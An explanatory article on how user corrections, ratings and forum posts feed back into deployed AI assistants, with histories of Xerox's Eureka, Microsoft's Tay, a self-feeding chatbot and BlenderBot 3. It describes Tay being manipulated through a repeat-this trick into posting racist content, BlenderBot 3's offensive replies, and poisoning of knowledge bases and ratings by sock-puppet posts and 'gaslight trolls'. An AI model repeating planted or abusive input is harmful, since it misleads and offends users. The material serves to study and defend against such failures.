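# How user corrections and forum posts feed back into deployed AI assistants

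## How a correction or a forum post changes later answers

AI assistants can keep changing after release because people correct them and write about the subjects they cover. A support assistant may search help articles that staff rewrote last week after a complaint. A coding assistant may repeat an answer that someone posted on Stack Overflow. Users' thumbs-up ratings may partly shape the manner of a chatbot's next version. Each of these is a feedback loop, in which a person reacts to an answer and the reaction changes later answers, often for other people. Xerox technicians used the same idea in the 1990s, when they shared reviewed repair tips.

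### What an assistant draws on

A deployed assistant is a language-model system in real use. The model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce plausible continuations. What it has learned is stored in its *weights*, billions of numbers that nobody can read as sentences. The operator (the company or department that runs the assistant) supplements the model with material in ordinary language. Instructions, such as "answer only questions about our equipment", go to the model with every question. A memory holds notes from earlier conversations. The assistant also searches a *knowledge base* of material such as manuals, help articles, repair tips and past cases.

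*Retrieval* means searching a collection for passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model before it answers. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), a study of repair instructions for large industrial systems, describes the usual method. Software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks, and finds those closest in meaning to the question. To measure closeness, it represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the directions in which two lists point (cosine similarity). The model then answers using the question and the closest chunks. Its weights stay the same, so a new sentence in a manual can change later answers without any training. In that study, the procedures were so similar that the search often failed to rank the right one first or to return it at all, though the model could make up for some of this when it read the results.

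### The E-41 correction in five steps

In an invented example, a pump stops and displays fault code E-41. The technician asks the maintenance assistant, which finds the manual's page on E-41 and repeats its advice to replace the pump's sensor. She replaces it, but the fault is back the next morning. This time she opens the cable housing, finds a corroded connector and cleans it, and the pump runs. The old sensor had been fine. Trouble of this sort is common enough in real plants. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) interviewed process industry analysts for *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, and fewer false alarms, particularly from cable and sensor faults, were among the analysts' main wishes.

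Her discovery can help the next technician only if someone *captures* it. She might type "E-41 was a corroded connector, the sensor was fine" under the assistant's answer. This is a *correction*, a user's statement that an answer or document is wrong, whether or not it gives the right answer. Corrections are a form of *explicit feedback*, the judgments people give on purpose through ratings, comments or edited answers. *Implicit feedback* is a judgment that the system infers from behaviour. If she had written nothing and asked about E-41 again the next morning, the system could have inferred that the first answer might have failed, but not why. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4 per cent contained any feedback, and some of it was as brief as "wrong".

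Yet feedback can supply information the model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve answers that real users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it; a small model did so in 53 and 26 per cent. Another model graded the results, and its grades on these conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Its grades were much more reliable on errors that the researchers had planted, where seeing the complaint raised the large model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent.

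*Vetting* is checking a contribution before the system may reuse it. The *validator*, a person with recognised expertise, can approve, edit or reject it. A senior engineer reviewing the E-41 correction would want to know whether the connector really caused the fault and which pumps the advice applies to. Feedback of every kind raises this question of scope. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9 per cent as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found an error in the recipe.

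The engineer's work is easier with good *provenance*, the record of who contributed something, when, and on what evidence. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a maintenance system that extracts facts from work orders and stores each one with the exact words it came from and a status of proposed, verified or rejected. AI agents may propose facts, but only people can verify them. When the same fault keeps returning without a recorded cause, the system drafts a question for the technician who has worked on it most.

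The correction is then *stored*. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) describes a teaching assistant for students that appends an instructor's corrected answer to its documents and rebuilds the search indexes. Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, who run support assistants for several companies, write each correction as a short separate entry (*Iterate Until Retrieved*, 2026). They leave the customer's manual unchanged because changing one sentence can disrupt a procedure of many steps. The entry stays unpublished until the customer's knowledge owner approves it, unless the customer has chosen automatic publication. An entry for the pump might read: "On pumps with the unsealed connector, E-41 often comes from corrosion. Inspect and clean the connector before replacing the sensor."

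A stored correction affects later answers only if a search finds it, and this *reuse* often fails. A technician who asks why "pump 7 keeps tripping after washdown" needs the entry about E-41 and the connector but mentions neither. Hazoom and colleagues stored corrections as plain short entries and replayed 110 real questions on the same points. The search found the right entry for 52.3 per cent of the questions, and the answer cited it for 41.3 per cent. Rewriting the entries until searches using test questions found them raised these figures to 77.3 and 68.1 per cent.

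Last, someone has to *observe the result*. *The Purpose Behind the Practices*, the Consortium for Service Innovation's guide for support staff, makes this part of daily work under the rule "Reuse is Review", which means that whoever uses an article also checks it and flags or fixes what is wrong. Hazoom and colleagues measured the effect of their entries by hiding them from a random fifth of users for five days. Thumbs-up ratings from those users fell by about 11 per cent relative to the trend among everyone else, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). A thumbs-up is weak evidence that a repair worked, though, and for E-41 it would be better to know whether the cleaned pumps were still running a month later.

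The technician might instead post her discovery on a public forum. Her post is *user-generated content*, text the public posts on sites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow or Wikipedia, and an assistant with web search can retrieve the thread much as it retrieves a page of the manual. The loop is the same, but the operator no longer controls it. Other readers and the site's moderators do any vetting, the site stores the text, and the operator may never learn that the advice exists. Löwenmark and colleagues gave their prototype web search, and they want users to verify the results because nobody has moderated them.

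### Four places where the change can take effect

*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, mainly distinguishes stores outside the model, which people can inspect and update, from memory inside the model's own components. The connector advice could end up in either. Outside the weights, it could be stored in three places.

| Place | How fast it acts | Whom it reaches | How easy to inspect | How easy to undo |
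|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document's text | Once the search index includes it | Everyone whose search finds it | Easy, since it is plain text | Easy, except for copies and summaries |
| The ranking of search results | At once for a fixed rule, after training for a learned ranker | Everyone whose question the ranking affects | Easy for a rule, harder for a learned ranker | Restore the old rule or ranker |
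| Stored instructions or memory | From the next message or conversation | All users for shared instructions, often one user for memory | Easy while the text is short | Edit or delete the text |
| The model's weights | After training and release | Everyone on the new version | Very hard | Return to an older version, or retrain |

Speed is the strongest argument for changing text. In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the delay between a correction and a consistent change in the answers *correction lag*. They compared storing corrections for retrieval with training a model on them. Across three question-answering tests, stored corrections raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.3 almost at once. The better of two training methods raised it from 52.5 to 57.3 after a longer wait, and stopping the training early to shorten the wait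 reduced the gain. Text is also easy to delete, but a deleted record often remains in summaries that software made from it earlier (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026, *Always-On Agents*). An operator who withdraws the E-41 entry has to look for those summaries too.

A change in ranking affects which documents the model receives first, but not the documents themselves. Raj's system ranks causes of failure rather than documents, and its arithmetic shows how much a validator's decision can matter. Each past work order adds weight to the cause it names. The weight is 1 if a person has verified that cause, 0 if a person has rejected it, and otherwise the software's own confidence, a number between 0 and 1. A technician's statement about the machine adds 1.2 while it is unverified and 2.0 once it is verified. If three old work orders name the sensor as the cause, each with a confidence of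 0.6, the sensor has a total of 1.8. The technician's unverified statement gives the connector 1.2 out of 3.0, or 40 per cent, so the sensor still ranks first. Once the engineer verifies the statement, the connector has 2.0 out of 3.8, about 53 per cent, and ranks first. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the assistants of Hazoom and colleagues, like many others, use a learned ranker, a trained model whose scores come with no such breakdown.

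Instructions suit advice that applies everywhere. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Intel that adds style guidance to the instructions and adds factual corrections to the passages retrieved for similar questions. By that rule, "list the safety steps first" is an instruction, while the connector advice belongs with the documents, so that it stays out of answers about other faults. A correction saved in memory reaches only the people who share that memory. If the assistant keeps the E-41 note only in the technician's personal memory, the night shift will go on replacing sensors. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, in which one bad entry can affect many later steps.

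Changing a model's weights requires training. *Preference tuning* is training that makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. A *reward signal* is a score used in training to favour some answers over others, and user ratings can supply it. OpenAI, for example, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Ding and colleagues note that nobody can delete a fact from a model's weights the way they would delete a row from a database. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists two ways to remove data from a trained model: retraining it from scratch or from an earlier saved state, and adjusting the weights to remove the data's influence approximately. *Rollback*, a return to an earlier saved version, is quicker but also discards every improvement made since.

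*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested ways of improving models over a series of tasks and found that methods that change only the prompt were insufficient in most settings. Training might still be needed to teach a general skill, such as telling wiring faults from sensor faults, but it is hardly needed to add one fact about a connector.

Rollback is also rare outside the model's weights. In their survey of assistants with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they coded offered any form of rollback. Even where rollback is available, it can't recover the cost of the sensors that technicians have already thrown away.

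### Honest error, drift and poisoning

The technician may be mistaken, or right only about her own pumps. If the entry leaves out the words "with the unsealed connector", someone at another site could clean a sound connector while a sensor fails. Hazoom and colleagues guard against this by stating the scope in the entry, so one that covers only "portal v8.2" of a software product does little harm to users of a later version. Löwenmark and colleagues give their prototype separate knowledge bases for individual machines. Checking a correction against old records is of limited help because the records also contain errors. In Raj's test on synthetic work orders, the system misdiagnosed five of 28 recurring faults, and in two of those five the most frequently recorded cause was also wrong.

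To measure how much damage honest errors do, Bang and colleagues replaced some of the answers in their stored corrections with wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, the score fell only from 52.5 to 49.9 with a quarter of the answers wrong. With three quarters wrong, it fell to 32.5, well below the 44.8 the system scored before it received any corrections.

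*Drift* is a gradual, unintended change in a system's content or behaviour over repeated rounds of feedback, and it can happen even when every contribution is true. Du describes how an assistant that repeatedly condenses its own notes loses rare details. In Du's example, a warning never to call a company's live database directly may survive the first summary but disappear by the third. The E-41 entry could lose its details in the same way. "On pumps with the unsealed connector, E-41 often comes from corrosion" could become "E-41 often comes from corrosion", and some months later "for E-41, clean the connector". Each shortening looks harmless next to the previous version, so a reviewer has to compare the latest text with the original.

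*Poisoning* is deliberately contributing material or ratings to change what a system tells other people. A dealer in sensors might post under a dozen names that E-41 always means a dead sensor. NIST uses the word for attacks on training, and its real-world examples involve systems that kept updating on incoming data. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter. Ding and colleagues also apply the word to stored memory, where a planted entry can go unused until long after the attacker has left. The dealer's post may match, word for word, one by an honest mechanic who has only ever seen E-41 caused by a dead sensor. An engineer who tests the claim on a pump will find that both posts are wrong, but will need the posts' provenance to discover that the dozen names belong to one dealer.

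## The 1990s: Xerox technicians share reviewed repair tips

In the 1990s Xerox ran a system called Eureka, a loop much like the one for fault E-41 but without a language model. Photocopier technicians wrote up repairs that the manuals lacked, expert colleagues checked them, and technicians in other cities looked them up. Eureka's developers, the anthropologist who advised them, and an outside critic have published accounts that differ a good deal on how well it worked.

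### An expert system for faults that everyone knew

The project began as an *expert system*, an older kind of artificial intelligence that applies rules taken from specialists. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) spent several years building it to help technicians diagnose faults, and in 1991 they showed it to some technicians. Brand writes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, a history of Xerox's repair work, that the technicians called it ingenious but saw little use for it, because it covered only common faults that they could already recognise and fix. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), two of the developers, write in *Communal knowledge sharing* that technicians really needed help where no standard solution seemed to apply. In such cases they often invented a solution and told the rest of their group about it. So the researchers gave up on the rules and set out to circulate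 the technicians' own solutions.

Xerox's service organisation was slower to learn this. In 1993 it tested laptops whose tools included an expert system for some of its products. Orr (2000), in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, reports only one real fault that he or the observers he knew had seen the expert system solve.

### Repairs told as stories

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at PARC, took Xerox's training course for technicians and then followed them on their calls. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) describes the company's official position that technicians needed only to know how to read and how to use hand tools, because the documentation would direct the work. But Orr saw that individual copiers had quirks, new kinds of failure kept appearing, and the manuals prescribed sequences of tests without explaining what the tests were for. Technicians who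 got stuck asked each other, and the answer often came as a story about an earlier repair, which Orr called a "war story".

Brand reprints a nine-sentence story about the Xerox 1075 copier. A short circuit in a dicorotron, a part that manages some of the electric fields that make the copy, used to burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced a tougher board that survived the short, but the machine then crashed and displayed the code E053. The manual's page on E053 listed parts to replace but never mentioned dicorotrons, so technicians could spend hours fitting new parts without stopping the crashes. The storyteller and a colleague lost four hours this way. Eventually they ran the copier long enough for a second code, F066, to appear, and the page for F066 led them to the dead dicorotron.

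Orr and Crowfoot explain that such stories work because details of the situation give listeners a reason to believe the facts and show where the facts are known to hold. A good story therefore includes its provenance and scope, in the terms used for the pump. The teller can also add detail when a listener looks puzzled, and listeners usually know how competent the teller is.

A story told aloud reaches only the people present. In destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips*, Tom Ruddy, who directed knowledge management for Xerox's service arm, said the usual audience was ten or fifteen people, out of 24,000 technicians worldwide.

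One remedy was to let people talk over longer distances. Xerox's Denver district gave five work groups two-way radios, and after six months the technicians were sure the radios helped with diagnosis, spare parts, morale and training newcomers. Head office wanted to see savings in dollars, and Brand writes that once it found some, it concluded that it could employ fewer technicians. Xerox eventually gave radios to its whole service force. Radios let listeners ask questions, but they left no record for technicians who met the same fault later.

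Technicians had good reasons not to write repairs down. One never made notes in his manual because an inspector might take them as a sign of nonstandard service, so he kept his tips on a separate sheet that the inspectors didn't see. Another phoned in a better way to install a machine, heard nothing for six months, then found his idea in a company bulletin under the name of the person who had taken the call. He never submitted another idea. In France, where Xerox judged each district's performance against the others, technicians told the PARC researcher Olivier Raiman that they didn't want to share at all, according to destinationCRM. Raiman noticed that they told war stories anyway.

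### The Colombus trial

The service managers at head office saw no value in the project and refused to pay for it. Raiman's team went to France instead, with money from PARC and Xerox France. Their first trial, Colombus, tested whether written tips helped technicians. It used 100 to 200 tips, each in four parts: symptom, cause, test and action. In that form, the pump entry would give E-41 as the symptom, a corroded connector as the cause, opening the cable housing as the test and cleaning the connector as the action. The test lets a reader check whether the tip fits before acting on it.

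Forty technicians worked with the tips on laptops for two months, while 40 similar technicians worked without them. The researchers compared the groups on standard Xerox measures, including the cost of parts, service time, unscheduled maintenance calls, interrupted calls and callbacks. Brand reports that parts costs and average service time were each about 10 per cent lower in the group with the tips. The other measures did not differ significantly.

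This was a decent design for a first test, with a comparison group and measures that Xerox already collected. The number of repairs was probably large enough. At Xerox's later worldwide rate of around 500 calls a year per technician, each group would have handled more than 3,000 calls in the two months. The small number of technicians is a bigger weakness, because a few unusually fast or careful people can shift the average of a group of 40, and matching can't balance qualities that nobody recorded. The technicians with the tips also had laptops and training, and the trial can't separate the effects of those from the effect of the tips. Hasty repairs can fail and require another visit, so it is reassuring that callbacks did not clearly rise, but a trial of this size could easily miss a small increase.

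Two months was also too short to learn whether technicians would keep writing tips, or whether the tips would stay useful as the machines changed. Colombus measured how much good tips helped the people who read them, but Eureka would also need people to write and check them.

Later figures were lower. Ruddy told destinationCRM in 2000 that technicians were saving about 5 per cent on call length and another 5 per cent on materials. Savings often fall when a trial with trained users becomes a service for everyone. Brand also cites the developers' report that French service figures, once average or worse for Europe, became 5 to 20 per cent better than the European average, depending on the product. That comparison had no matched group, so other changes in France may account for part of the gain.

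### From a technician's note to a published tip

After the trial, Xerox France opened the system, now named Eureka, to all 1,300 of its technicians through Minitel, the French national network of computer terminals. Management insisted that technical authorities approve every tip, and the developers arranged for those authorities to be expert technicians whom the tip writers already trusted. Whalen and Bobrow consider this choice of reviewers the crucial factor in getting people to rely on the tips.

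A technician submitted a tip, which now had three parts (problem, cause and solution). Within days a validator picked it up and discussed it with the technician, then edited or rejected it. Accepted tips went out to everyone under the technician's name. The PARC researchers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, whom Brand quotes, also describe a second, central review, where technicians and engineers removed duplicates and called in product specialists to settle disputes.

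A validator talking with a tip's author could ask which model the tip was about or what else the author had tried, much as listeners might question someone telling a story. A quick reply also mattered to people who remembered a colleague waiting six months for one.

One published tip concerns jams with Xerox's coated paper. Its solution begins "Contrary to what we have been taught" and explains which way up to load the paper in a particular tray. The technician should then show the customer how to check the paper for curl. As a last resort, the technician can coat part of the paper path with a fluid that lasts for 10,000 to 15,000 copies. The author signed the tip with his name, employee number and district, and invited questions.

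Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians helping to design the system declined because they expected payment per tip to bring in more tips of lower quality. They asked for their names on the tips instead. A name on a tip built its author's reputation, which technicians already competed for through their stories, and made it hard for anyone else to take the credit. Whalen and Bobrow call reputation the greatest motivator, and at one meeting in Canada technicians gave a colleague a standing ovation for his tips. KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge* gives a slightly different account, in which the team tried financial incentives first and then found that recognition worked better.

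Xerox did eventually pay for tips in Canada, but only for those a validator had accepted. This removes the reward for sheer volume, though it may also make it harder for a validator to reject a colleague's tip. The money didn't excite everyone. When Orr watched Eureka in use in Montreal and Vancouver, one technician enthusiastically described two clever repairs to him. When asked about writing them up, the technician lost his enthusiasm and said he supposed he should, for "fifty dollars or something".

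In its first year in France, Eureka gained about one validated tip a day, and technicians consulted it more than twice a week on average. About a fifth of the technicians wrote the tips.

### Canada, the United States and the world

In 1996 Mark Hill, a senior manager in Canada, invited the team over. Canada had no Minitel, so the developers adapted Eureka to an electronic bulletin board that some technicians already dialled into from their laptops. The Canadian system opened in early 1997 with tips for 20 products. Soon it held 1,900 validated tips for 76 products, and maintenance costs had fallen by 5 to 8 per cent. Technicians in Minneapolis copied the Canadian software without permission and began using it.

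The official launch in the United States in June 1998 went less well. The developers had wanted technicians who liked Eureka to visit other groups and show it to them, an approach that had worked in France and Canada. Management instead sent CDs to field managers, with a training module for technicians to work through by themselves, and use spread slowly. Even so, technicians in Europe, Latin America and Asia asked for the system before the American rollout was finished. By early 2001, technicians had written close to 50,000 tips.

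The best-known tip came from Gilles Robert, a technician in Montreal. DocuColor 40 copiers around the world were failing intermittently with an error code, and Xerox had already replaced half a dozen of them. Robert found that two fifty-cent fuse holders could oxidise and disturb a five-volt signal, and that wiping them with alcohol fixed the fault. About a month later, technicians in São Paulo had spent three days on a copier with the same problem, which would have cost about $40,000 to replace. According to destinationCRM, Ruddy, who was in Rio de Janeiro setting up the Brazilian Eureka, typed in a few keywords and found Robert's tip.

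The growing number of tips put a strain on the validators. KMWorld reported more than 400 new tips a month, and a validator had to read each one, talk to its author and edit it. Xerox expected quick reviews but didn't reduce the validators' ordinary work or pay them for the time they spent reviewing. The process relied on the technicians' enthusiasm, which made it fragile even as Xerox was coming to depend on it.

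Storing Eureka on laptops created another problem. Technicians could search it without a telephone line, but their copies became outdated between updates. In 2000, about 15,000 of the 19,000 technicians with Eureka were active users who updated their copies every week. Some of the other 4,000 may have been reading old tips, because a validator's corrections and withdrawals reached a laptop only when its copy was updated. Technicians also complained of redundancy, since many people had written tips about the same faults, and reviewing each new tip did not prevent this.

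Managers also feared errors, and a single flawed tip was enough to alarm them. The concern was reasonable, because Eureka could now deliver one person's mistake to thousands of others. But they were holding the tips to a standard that the company's official manuals didn't meet. Technicians had spent hours pursuing the wrong parts because they followed the manual's page on E053.

The tips could have helped correct the manuals. KMWorld says that people were using the database to rewrite the documentation for some products, and that Robert's fix went back to manufacturing. The developers, quoted by Brand, say there was no formal process for adding Eureka's tips to the documentation. Both accounts can be true if the rewriting happened only when someone took an interest.

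### An idealised story?

Business writers made Eureka a standard example of *knowledge management*, the effort to collect and reuse what a company's employees know. The earliest serious criticism came from Orr, who had advised the developers. After watching technicians in Canada, he concluded that Eureka worked well for supplying information and less well for sharing it. Almost every technician told him it had been useful, but he saw little use of it. He watched only one person write a tip and met only one other who had submitted any.

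Orr thought the designers had misunderstood writing. They had started from the notes that technicians made in their manuals, but those notes sit on the page where the writer will need them again, while a tip has to make sense to a stranger without that context. Technicians first have to notice that a repair is worth reporting, which is hard after ten years of servicing the same copier. They then have to fit the experience into database fields, with no listener to show what is missing, and send it to others for judgment. The one technician Orr saw write a tip had 21 years' experience and had worked as a specialist advising others. Orr feared that managers would assume the database had taken care of communication and forget the conversations technicians still relied on.

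His few sightings are consistent with the technicians' praise. KMWorld reports that users averaged ten "solves" a year, meaning cases where someone looked up a tip, applied it and fixed the fault. At that rate, an observer would have to follow one technician for about five weeks to see a single solve.

The fullest scholarly criticism, *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007), compares Orr's 1996 book with later accounts, above all a business-school case study from 2000. Orr describes the technicians' knowledge as spoken, local and improvised together. Much of it concerns customers, and management mostly gets in the way. The case study describes this knowledge as countable technical entries by individual authors, and a reader could easily suppose that senior management had come up with the whole idea. Cox points out that Xerox had reasons to like this version. It was selling Eureka as a product,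 and in 1996 it had hired a public relations agency, which picked five PARC research projects to improve the company's image. Cox guesses that Eureka was one of them.

Eureka's developers describe working like a guerrilla group because opposition at head office could have killed the project, so any account that credits senior management with the idea is wrong. In *Ten Years of Talking About Machines*, a reply to readers of his book, Orr (2006) insists that learning, stories and community come out of the work and can't be considered apart from it. The São Paulo story changes between tellings. In KMWorld's version, the local technicians find the tip themselves, and they replace a ninety-cent connector instead of cleaning a fifty-cent fuse holder.

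But Cox overstates the contrast in places. He describes Eureka's contents as purely technical, but the tip about coated paper includes advice to teach the customer something and an invitation for technicians to call its author. He also accepts that Eureka worked and saved Xerox money, and says he had no direct access to the company. He is criticizing how others interpreted Eureka, which does not affect the Colombus result.

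Whalen and Bobrow put the savings at over $100 million in a dozen years, or a little more than $8 million a year. Ruddy's estimate in 2000 was $6 million to $8 million a year. The two figures roughly agree, but they call for care because both come from people who worked on Eureka at Xerox, and Cox had only published documents to check them against. Ruddy's figure was based on 150,000 calls a year, out of some 12 million that technicians made, so Eureka saved an estimated $40 to $53 on each call it helped with. Replacing the copier in São Paulo would have cost at least as much as Eureka saved on 750 of those calls.

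## Chatbots learn from the people who use them, 2016 to 2022

A validator approved every Eureka tip before other technicians read it. Microsoft and Facebook wanted chatbots that would improve by talking with people, but with too many people for anyone to check each message. Their researchers had to work out which messages the chatbots should learn from, and whether that learning should change the model's weights at all.

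### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company's research arm and its Bing search team had built Tay to write like a good-humoured young American. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Anyone could write to the account, and the replies were public.

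eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating users' racist and political provocations and then writing its own. According to Neowin, one simple way to get such posts was to tell Tay to repeat a message, which then appeared under Tay's name. People shared these posts without showing the request. Microsoft took the bot offline within about a day.

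A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the company would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally re-released the bot five days later while testing it, then shut it down again after it posted about drugs.

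Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. Users may have taught Tay racism, as is usually said, but Microsoft never published the mechanism. Repeating a message on command requires no learning, but the posts that Tay composed itself are harder to explain. Users' tweets might have changed the model's weights, entered a store of phrases that Tay reused with other people, or only influenced the next reply in the same conversation. Because the mechanism is unknown, Tay is poor evidence about how chatbots learn, though it is good evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot within hours.

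### The chatbot that asked what it should have said

Three years later, *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described every step of such a loop. The paper's "self-feeding chatbot", built at Stanford and Facebook, made small talk with paid crowdworkers. At each turn it chose a reply from about 128,000 that people had written in earlier conversations.

After each message from the bot's partner, a second model estimated the partner's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had trained this model on 1,000 examples in which workers rated the bot's replies. It relied heavily on the partner's reaction, since a message like "What are you talking about?" is a strong hint that the bot's last reply made no sense. If the estimate was above 0.5, the conversation continued, and the system saved the partner's message as an example of a good reply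 at that point. If it was below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" The system saved the answer, and the bot asked for a new topic. From time to time, the researchers retrained the bot on everything it had collected.

The researchers also tried having the bot ask for help whenever it was unsure which reply to choose. At its best setting, this method caught 99 per cent of the bad turns, but 61 per cent of its alarms were false. The satisfaction model caught 84 per cent of the bad turns, and 16 per cent of its alarms were false. In small talk, a bot can be unsure because two replies are equally good, and it can also be confident in a bad reply.

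The researchers measured the gain by having the bot pick, from 20 candidates, the reply that a person had really given. A bot that started with 20,000 examples of human conversation picked correctly 30.3 per cent of the time, which rose to 39.7 per cent after training on 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 answers to its question. One that started with 131,000 examples improved only from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent. On average, 20,000 answers helped about as much as 60,000 saved messages, although only 53 per cent of the answers were sentences that the bot could have said word for word. Many of the others were instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!"

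Training the bot to imitate its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3 to 19.3 per cent. When the researchers kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the partner, accuracy still fell to 22.7 per cent. The estimates of satisfaction were good enough for deciding when the bot should ask for help, but not for choosing which of its own replies it should imitate.

Hancock and colleagues used the workers' messages without cleaning them, and later found that some workers had misunderstood the task or written poor replies. The bot improved despite these mistakes, but the workers had no particular reason to sabotage it. Small talk is also easier to learn from than most conversations with assistants, because both sides are doing the same thing, so the bot can copy the user's replies. A technician who asks about fault E-41 isn't showing the assistant how to answer. Only the replies to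 "What should I have said instead?" would carry over easily to an assistant.

### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Meta, formerly Facebook, opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. The bot could search the web and keep notes about the person it was talking to. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down they chose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, much as its predecessor had. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite Tay as a warning. They planned to retrain the model in large batches rather than during conversations, which left time to examine the data first.

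BlenderBot 3's offensive replies made the news within days. Fortune (2022) pointed out that Meta had predicted them at launch and cited them as a reason for collecting feedback. In an update to the bot's announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), research director Joelle Pineau called the replies painful to see but defended public tests as necessary. By then, users had flagged 0.11 per cent of 260,000 bot messages, or roughly 290, as inappropriate. Meta had not yet trained the bot on its conversations with the public, so the bot could not have learned any of these replies from users.

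It had trained the launch version on feedback from paid workers, after testing which kind of feedback helped most. Before one smaller model was trained on any feedback, people judged 49.3 per cent of its replies good. Training on comments in the workers' own words raised this to 51.3 per cent, and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised it to 55.5 per cent with the better of two methods. Workers could also say which step had failed (the search query, the choice of search result or the final wording) and supply a better version of it. Training on these corrections raised the figure to 56.7 per cent, and combining them with the thumbs ratings raised it to 59.1 per cent. A thumbs-down on the E-41 answer would likewise be more useful if the technician could add that the assistant had found the wrong page.

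The public was less careful than the paid workers. When crowdworkers reviewed a sample of users' messages to BlenderBot 3, they judged 31 per cent of them poor, and 42 per cent of the poor ones rude or inappropriate. The crowdworkers agreed with 70 per cent of users' likes and 79 per cent of their dislikes. The difference means little, because the researchers counted a reply as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made it easier to agree with a dislike than with a like.

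### Judging the message or the person

If a user marks an abusive message as safe, that label alone doesn't show whether it was a slip, but a slip is unlikely if the same user has mislabelled eight of ten messages. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested how much this kind of history helps. They built training sets of 200 messages, about ten per user, with each message labelled safe or unsafe. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The other half were simulated trolls, and the ordinary kind gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. They then trained a model on these labels and measured its errors on clean data, giving safe and unsafe messages equal weight.

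To find suspicious labels, researchers split the training messages into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. A label was suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. The simplest filter dropped every message with a suspicious label. A second dropped all messages from any user with too many suspicious labels. A third dropped all messages from the worst users, then the suspicious messages from everyone else.

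A fourth method gave each message a score that depended partly on its author:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the author's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability that the model assigns to it, and α sets how much the single message counts. With α at 0.5, a label with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if its author's other labels average 0.9, and 0.45 if they average 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the label only in the first case.

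The table gives the error rates. "Careless users" labelled messages at random 80 per cent of the time, and "gaslight trolls" wrote only disguised abuse and labelled it all safe.

| Treatment of the training data | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Careless users | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
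| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Score message and author together | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Remove bad data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Using a person's record to help judge each message worked. Judging people alone did worse than judging messages alone, because it discarded all of the trolls' labels, including the fifth that were correct. Ju and colleagues conclude that methods which consider the user work best, which is a broader claim than their figures support.

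Every filter in the table did more harm than good against gaslight trolls, who wrote abuse without swear words. A model can recognise such abuse only from its meaning, and the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of it, so the model meant to detect false labels had learned from those labels. The filter for single messages caught only 12 per cent of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71 per cent of what it removed came from honest users. A filter that learns from the contributions it checks can fail in this way whenever dishonest users all lie in the same way. This weakness also matters when attackers deliberately misuse ratings, a problem researchers studied from 2024.

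On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, using both the message and its author's record again identified bad messages better than using the message alone. But the test didn't cover false ratings, and people who chat rudely don't necessarily rate dishonestly.

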